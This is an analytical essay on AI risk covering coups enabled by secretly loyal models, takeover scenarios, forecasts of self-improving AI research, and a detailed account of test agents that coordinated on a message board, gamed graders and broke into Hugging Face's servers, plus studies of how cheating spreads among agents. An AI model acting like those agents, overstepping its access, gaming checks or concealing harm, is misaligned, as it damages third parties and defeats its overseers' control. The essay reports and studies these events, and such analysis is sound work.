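David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has a historical reply to the point about ownership. He told Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Owning the old sources of wealth therefore doesn't guarantee a share of the new wealth. But the new wealth went to other people, such as factory owners, so the example doesn't show humanity as a whole losing out.

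Davidson also makes the strongest opposing case he can. In his scenario, about 20 developers and hundreds of smaller companies compete to sell agents. The agents do not seek power, but they flatter their users and pursue pointless projects of their own when they can. People who let the agents act freely get ahead of people who don't, and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. A shrinking minority objects. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but it requires agents to stay slightly misaligned for many years. He thinks the millions of AI systems working on alignment would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

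The dispute matters less to someone who owns no shares in an AI company, because that person has no say under either account. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring humanity's effective influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but note that the number doesn't show how people divide that influence among themselves.

### Agents that would not refuse an order

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted commandos to storm the Russian parliament. The officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this kind of check, because a leader with enough robots and agents would not need soldiers or officials to agree. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about nuclear weapons, where human judgment has helped prevent a world war. It also warns that generals may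 consider it irresponsible to keep people in jobs that AI does faster.

Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup easier:

| Danger | How it could arise | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Agents openly loyal to one leader | A president insists that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody settles what it should do if an order is illegal | No single person may command enough military AI to stage a coup |
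| Agents secretly loyal to someone | A company head has agents build a hidden allegiance into the next model | Independent auditors examine the model, its training data and its code; armies buy from several suppliers |
| A few people with far better AI than anyone else | A developer keeps its strongest model for a handful of executives or officials | Developers share capabilities with auditors, legislators and others |

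A secret loyalty in one AI model could spread to its successors. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the company's researchers with agents that follow orders. The executive tells them to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model does the same to its successor. Years later, a descendant controls military drones, and the army's inspectors can't find the loyalty because the company has better AI than they do. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them, but Forethought says today's versions are crude and easy to detect.

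The plotters would need only part of the army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that some took only a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. A leader could also take over slowly, without robots, by replacing civil servants who might leak or resign.

These scenarios assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and some also need robots that can replace soldiers. The least convincing scenario is a company secretly building its own army, because factories use a lot of metal and electricity and are hard to hide. A slow takeover by an elected leader seems more plausible to me, because elected leaders already do this and AI agents would mainly make it easier.

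Anyone who tried this would also have to trust the agents. Forethought accepts that misaligned agents might help with a coup and then take power themselves. A reader of the LessWrong version of the report commented that plotters could not easily have other people monitor the agents, because they would be hiding the plot from those people. An attempted coup could therefore end in the AI takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

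### How large a lead would be decisive

The same worry exists between countries and between companies. Its extreme form is the decisive strategic advantage described in the dominance doctrine. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress becomes fast enough, whoever reaches AGI first will for a time be able to determine the world's future alone. The winner could choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to. How likely this is depends on how fast progress becomes, how far it goes, and how few projects take part.

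A simple calculation shows why speed matters so much. Suppose that two projects improve at the same steady rate, that their capability doubles every *D* months, and that one is *L* months ahead. Then:

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(*L*/*D*)

If AI capability doubles every year, a developer with a six-month lead has a model about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. With monthly doubling, the same lead makes the model 64 times as capable. A lead that hardly matters today could therefore become enormous if agents took over AI research and sped it up, unless the rival stole the model or progress hit a limit.

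Even a 64-fold advantage in some measure of capability would not be enough to disarm a country with nuclear submarines, and Bauschard's doubts about how a better model would lead to military domination apply here too. But a faction that wants to take over its own country needs much less, because it only has to overcome the legislature, the courts and whatever part of the army resists. A coup could therefore become possible well before any country could dominate the world.

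The market for AI is already fairly concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88% of businesses' paid use of language models through programming interfaces. That is far from one project with no rivals, but it means that a fault in one company's model could affect many businesses at once.

### Boaz Barak's bad decade

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, asked in July 2026 what would most likely have gone wrong if AI turned out badly over the next decade or so. His essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, gives his own opinions, not his employers'. He considers catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, a global shift toward authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine.

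Barak worries less about a permanent underclass than about the loss of democracy. He thinks a government will have to respond to widespread economic pain as long as people can vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections may continue after they have stopped deciding much. Barak also describes a way democracy could fail, which he calls a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter". If a government told these agents to investigate its political opponents, they would do it without leaking, blowing the whistle or resigning.

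One response is to train agents to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, as Anthropic's published principles for Claude require. Barak shares this aim but thinks relying on an AI's character will fail, because an agent working on classified material sees only part of the situation and can't go home and talk to a neighbour about it. He also considers it undemocratic for a company to build an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself which secrets to publish. He would rather give legislatures, courts and journalists their own strong AI to monitor the government. An AI monitor could read every document, and its owners could erase its memory afterwards, which would make it safer to trust with secrets.

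I think he is right about the agent's limited view, but oversight can't really replace refusal. Oversight usually finds wrongdoing afterward, which is too late if a coup has succeeded. An agent can refuse an order to arrest the members of a parliament without leaking anything.

Barak expects AI to go well on the whole, but guesses that if it turns out badly, it will probably be through a hot mess. That category is so broad that it would get a lot of probability in any case. His example begins with job losses and a public backlash that slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, and companies save it for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack, and the US government restricts new models to developers and security agencies. China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

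### Where the remedies conflict

In that story, the government restricts AI to prevent another attack, but this makes matters worse by leaving the best models with a few people working in secret. Barak sees this as a general tension between control and distribution, since some dangers call for fewer people to have access to powerful AI and others for more.

The clearest example is a proposal to merge all Western work on AGI into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that this would probably reduce racing between Western companies, leaving more time for safety. But it would also remove rivals with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and tie the project more closely to a single president. China might respond by speeding up. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but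 it calls the question very unclear.

Whether a merger would reduce the total danger depends on the size of each risk. Let *T* be the chance of an AI takeover with several projects, and *P* the chance that a small group seizes power, counting these as separate outcomes. Suppose that a merger would cut *T* by a third and double *P*. It would reduce the total danger only if *T* is more than three times *P*. For example, the total would fall from 35% to 30% if *T* were 30% and *P* were 5%, but it would rise from 20% to nearly 27% if both were 10%. Two people who agree on a merger's effects could therefore still disagree about whether to merge, because they start from different estimates of *T* and *P*.

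Other measures involve similar trade-offs:

| Measure | How it could reduce the danger from AI | How it could concentrate power |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the strongest models from the public | Fewer criminals can misuse them | Those with access gain a large advantage over everyone else |
| Pausing development | Safety research has time to catch up | Today's leaders keep their lead, and inspectors may need intrusive powers |
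| Running one international project | Countries have less reason to race | Nobody outside the project can match it |

Barak compares the second case to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which locked in the advantage of countries that had already tested a bomb. He still wants a verified pause to be an option. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours the third case as the best realistic way to govern the arrival of superintelligence, but lists concentration of power among the main reasons for hesitation.

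It may be possible to design a central project that limits its own power, for instance by training the models but letting many companies adapt and sell them. But Forethought points out that such limits are a matter of policy, so the project could drop them once it was strong enough. Competition limits a company's power in a way the company can't undo just by changing its own policy.

A few measures reduce both dangers. Good security would stop thieves from taking a model and make it harder for insiders to tamper with it. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company could look for secret loyalties as well as misalignment, if they could see the training data and code. Barak was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040: Plan A*, whose authors mostly worry about takeover, calls for complete openness about research and wide access to AI.

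He also argues that developers should keep releasing their best models to the public, with close monitoring. If a model is reliable enough to defend a country or train its own successor, he reasons, a company should be able to make it safe enough to sell. This conclusion suits OpenAI, which earns money from wide access. He also overlooks that a developer can watch a few hundred employees far more closely than a billion customers. But he is right that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it harmless, because the few people who can still use it are the ones best placed to misuse it.

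## How fast agents are improving, and what outside forecasters expect

How bad these outcomes get depends partly on how much time people have to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the changes to take decades, while Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Part of the gap comes from uncertainty about recursive self-improvement. Once agents do most AI research, each improvement could make the next one come sooner, or improvements could become so hard to find that progress barely speeds up.

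### When improvement feeds on itself

A gain in AI capability has two opposite effects on the next gain. Better agents speed up research, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones take more work. Let *s* be the factor by which a doubling of capability speeds up research, and *d* the factor by which the next doubling takes more work. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *d*/*s*

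Progress accelerates if *s* is larger than *d*, and slows down if *d* is larger.

The size of *s* depends on more than the agents, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

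Suppose that each doubling of capability also doubles research labour, because agents can do more of the work, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. The formula then gives the speedups below. The amounts of extra work are invented.

| Example | Research speeds up by (*s*) | Extra work for the next doubling (*d*) | Months for each of the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments doubles each time | 2 | 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
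| Computing power stays fixed | 1.46 | 1.5 | 12, 12.3, 12.6, 12.9 |
| Computing power doubles, but the problems get much harder | 2 | 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

Four doublings take less than three years in the first example, just over four years in the second and about eight years in the third. Taken literally, the first example implies infinitely many doublings within 48 months, which is impossible. Long before then, the developer would have to double its computing power every few weeks, but chip factories take years to build.

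The second example is very close to the tipping point. If each doubling of capability multiplied research labour by 2.2 instead of 2, progress would speed up slightly even with fixed computing power. That might happen if agents got better at choosing experiments as well as running them. The real values of *s* and *d* are far too uncertain to rule out either result, so careful people can accept the same mechanism and expect very different futures.

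Narayanan argues that the rest of a software engineer's job limits the gain from faster coding, and the same applies to AI researchers. Kwa argues that if coding takes half of Anthropic staff's time and their other work is a strict bottleneck, even instantaneous coding would at most double their output.

### Longer tasks and cheaper answers

METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast agents are improving. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it is based on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors do most of the tasks, and METR takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the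 task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and an agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. An agent can also succeed consistently on some tasks near its horizon and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

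METR earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised figures of January 2026, put the recent rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. It also predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

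Growth did not slow in the first months of 2026, when the longest measured horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. METR then began to run out of hard tasks. It had acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The reports that GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work therefore describe tasks far longer than METR's set could reliably measure in May.

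There are also reasons not to read an eight-hour horizon as a day of an employee's work. The contractors knew nothing about the project beforehand, so they were more like new hires than experienced staff. The tasks had clear instructions and answers that a computer could check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

The cost of using AI has fallen even faster than horizons have grown. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that was much faster than the average. Cheaper AI feeds the loop directly, because the same budget pays for more agents. But it does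 less to relieve a shortage of computing power for experiments, since training a new model to test an idea is a separate cost.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether the loop has started. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the assessment.

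METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

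METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in three steps:

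1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the total rate.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increased, it would have to increase by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
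3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount by now.

She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close. But each step relies on a rough assumption, and she accepts that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Staff estimates are also weak support. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind offered little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

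Tadepalli disputes AI's 80% share. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for *training* did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection is about computing power for *experiments*. If AI made Anthropic's researchers several times faster, the company would have had a strong reason to let them run several times as many experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share below 50%. His calculation is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, so it isn't conclusive, but AI's share matters a good deal to the forecast. A company can multiply its research labour as soon as it has a better model, but it has to buy more chips and find electricity for them. The more of this year's acceleration came from extra chips, the closer Anthropic is to the second example in the table.

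Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but readers have to take METR's judgment about the 80% largely on trust.

Anthropic's own disclosures are consistent with this. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports an October study by Anthropic in which agents' working hours had reached six times those of human employees. That figure measures how heavily the company uses agents, not how much their work is worth. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private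 version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because 2 is close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In this case, the public statement made progress sound slower than the private one did.

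### Dates for different milestones

Six members of the AI Futures Project changed their forecasts five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has been progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before. This roughly matches METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The speedup surprised them, because in the forecasts they published in August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

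They extrapolated from the new figures in several ways to estimate when an AI could replace the best human researchers. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speedups reported by staff gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most of them start from Anthropic's data or METR's analysis of it, so if that evidence overstates the acceleration, most of the dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

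The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*).

The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) in April and May. It published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

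| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
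| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2028 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2030 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens this century |

The dates in the last two rows assume the milestone happens this century, so they are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. The median superforecaster gave the milestone an 80% chance of happening this century, which implies roughly a 40% chance of it happening by 2047.

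Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. An AI could replace AI researchers while being a poor lawyer or teacher, and the panel expected about 20 years between agents that reliably do a day's programming and AI that beats good professionals at everything. But definitions can't explain the difference between the second row and the last two. Being better than top experts at virtually all tasks is, if anything, harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet Lifland and colleagues think it might happen about two decades sooner.

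The forecasters also had different evidence, since the panel answered before the events of the summer and before METR's assessment. The panel also seems to have assumed that horizons would keep growing at the old rate. The longest 80% time horizon at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours, and all three groups (experts, superforecasters and the public) gave median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year. Doubling every seven months would give about 3.3 hours by then, while tenfold yearly growth would give about 7 hours.

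Timing probably explains a few years of the gap. Before the November update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the AI Futures Project who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. So METR's assessment moved the group's dates by perhaps a year or two. Similar news would have to move the panel's dates ten times as far to close the gap.

Most of the disagreement seems to be about the 20 years between the panel's two milestones. The experts and superforecasters apparently expect people to spend that time extending AI from programming to other occupations. Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to do that work in months, which is plausible only if *s* stays above *d* for several more doublings.

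### What Anthropic's staff know

A developer's employees see more of the evidence than any forecasting panel does. In an August 2026 survey, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

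There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Knowledge**: staff use stronger models, and use them more, so they see what is coming.
- **Selection**: people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join Anthropic, and perhaps to answer its surveys.
- **Stake**: staff will do well if AI does, which makes an optimistic forecast easier to believe.

Sacher and colleagues favor a version of the first. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff but 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Both groups reason alike about the consequences, since in each group people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that the two groups largely agree on what AI can do today. When the researchers put each person's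 answers into Anthropic's economic model, median US GDP growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference.

The time savings are good evidence that staff have different experiences, but part of the difference may come from their jobs, since many of them write software, which is what agents do best. An Anthropic programmer may be right about programming and still overestimate how soon AI will transform a hospital. The agreement about today's AI also suggests that secret knowledge explains less of the gap than one might expect.

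Other events this autumn support the knowledge explanation more strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support the view that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but that this view was hard to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models were included. Greenblatt, an outsider, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had estimated 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR published. METR's staff, who had no shares to sell, moved toward the company's view when they got access to the internal data.

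On the question about a Nobel-level discovery, the 91% already look closer to the truth. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months after the survey. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the proof seems at least as great an achievement as a discovery that would win one.

Selection still affects these forecasts, since the people at METR and the AI Futures Project also chose to work on AI because they thought it might become very powerful. Superforecasters are a useful check because they earned their title by forecasting other things. The Forecasting Research Institute could learn a lot by asking the same panel its question again now. If the superforecasters moved most of the way from 2047 to 2030 after reading METR's assessment, knowledge would explain most of the gap. If they barely moved, selection or a different view of the feedback loop would be a more likely explanation. Anthropic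 could run a similar check by surveying new employees before and after they get access to its internal models. This would also help separate the effect of knowledge from that of financial stake, because the employees' shareholdings would stay the same.

### What to look for in 2027

The clearest test would be for METR to repeat its assessment in autumn 2027, preferably at a second developer too. If the loop is accelerating, capability should by then be growing much more than twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. If limited computing power or harder problems are slowing the loop, growth should stay near double that rate or fall back. Only a large change would be convincing, because this year's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR could not reliably distinguish a rise to 2.5 from no rise, but it could probably detect a rise to four.

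A steady rate of two would fit neither side's view well. By Cotra's reasoning, AI would have to contribute more and more labour to maintain that rate, so agents would still be getting much more useful. But a steady rate would also mean that harder problems were using up the extra labour, and that the rapid takeoff Lifland and colleagues expect had not begun.

The rate of improvement should also be measured on open-ended tasks, not just those with checkable answers. If agents in 2027 do well on many open-ended projects like the two that Kapoor's team set, they will have overcome a weakness that the slow view depends on. If their benchmark scores rise but their open-ended research doesn't improve, that would support the slow view.

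Whether an AI that can replace the best researchers appears in 2027 is a less reliable test, because Lifland and colleagues made their forecast on the condition that nobody deliberately slows down. If developers slow down much more than Anthropic already has, the AI might not appear by then even if the forecast was right about development at full speed. Its arrival also wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is mainly about adoption.

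## Whether today's agents stay under control

Faster progress would be less worrying if people could reliably keep agents to their assigned tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary precautions to mostly be enough for this, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect control to fail once agents become capable enough. The most detailed evidence about today's agents comes from an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test.

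### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must exploit it to obtain a secret string of text, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It wanted to see the models' full abilities, so it left out many of the safeguards in its public products. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is public. The other, an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent, powered about 95% of the agents in the attack.

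METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a technical report by OpenAI, both published on August 26, describe what happened. Tens of thousands of agents took the test. Some had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and on July 8 one of these agents left a request for help where other agents could find it. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

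The agents didn't need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce their flags without solving the tasks, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they got the flags. Although OpenAI's version had no such check, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how it worked.

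The agents became surprisingly well organized. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents respected limits. When one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another agent vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first obeyed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that refused to join the attack at all. But METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so.

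The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems, and took four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The damage was small for such wide access, but OpenAI can take little credit for that. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible:

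| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using such a message board and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | The agents overload a shared service; OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the tests |
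| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |

OpenAI took nine days to link the break-in to its agents, and about ten weeks to understand what the message boards could lead to.

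News reports give differing numbers, mostly because they count different things. Both investigations date the break-in to July 11–13. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) spreads the attack over six days, but in METR's account that is how long the message board was active. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cites a figure of about 17,600 from Hugging Face, which is a count of actions, not agents.

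METR's account also has weaknesses, which METR acknowledges. The transcripts were so long that AI agents did most of the reading, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol lied. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

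### What kind of failure it was

On the most alarming reading, the incident was a small preview of a takeover. The agents collected access and credentials useful for many purposes, as the takeover argument predicts. By July 19 they also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which resembles the start of the route to takeover that Christiano describes. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

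The agents' aims fit this reading less well. They were trying to pass a test, and they lost interest in Hugging Face when its files didn't help. They often tried to get around automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. Agents plotting against their developer would probably not have discussed it in 70,000 messages on the developer's own servers. The incident still worried Amodei because agents can do great damage without wanting power for its own sake.

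OpenAI's technical report favors a less alarming explanation, that the attack was an "outlier scenario" caused by an unlucky combination of circumstances. Several of those circumstances were OpenAI's own mistakes. Its training had accidentally rewarded cheating. For example, one agent that was asked to recreate a piece of software found the original, copied it and earned a reward. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The tools that monitor models' written reasoning were not running on this test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also failed to act on several warnings.

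OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, and found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than 100-fold. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in. So the company could probably have prevented this particular attack, but it ran these checks itself and already knew what to look for.

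Agents from other companies have misbehaved in similar ways. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, by Stokel-Walker, describes a British safety test in which agents built on both companies' models took unauthorized actions online. OpenAI's mistakes therefore do more to explain how its agents got so far than why they tried.

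The number of agents explains much of the rest. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. A single agent doing that might have achieved nothing. But if each of *n* agents has the same independent chance *p* of doing something unusual, then:

P(at least one does it) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

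Suppose one agent in a thousand would think of leaving a note for the others. The chance that a note appears is 1% with ten agents, 63% with a thousand, and almost 100% with ten thousand.

Agents no longer act independently once they have seen a teammate cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough if other agents have already seen it.

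In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks, largely because responsibility was spread across the team. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

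The same thing seems to have happened in July. One of OpenAI's agents considered reporting some exposed credentials but decided that this was not its task. The remedies that worked for Srinivasan and colleagues are ordinary management practices, which lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expected a badly behaved agent to fail early, on unimportant work. In July, a fault that might have been harmless in a single agent reached another company's live systems within days.

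### How often agents cheat

If OpenAI's training was a large part of the problem, better training should reduce it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives some support for this. It measures how often agents running on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

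The table's figures come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
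| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates vary almost 80-fold, and nearly eightfold among the three Google models alone. Capable agents clearly don't have to cheat often, and it makes little sense to ask whether "AI agents" are under control without saying which ones.

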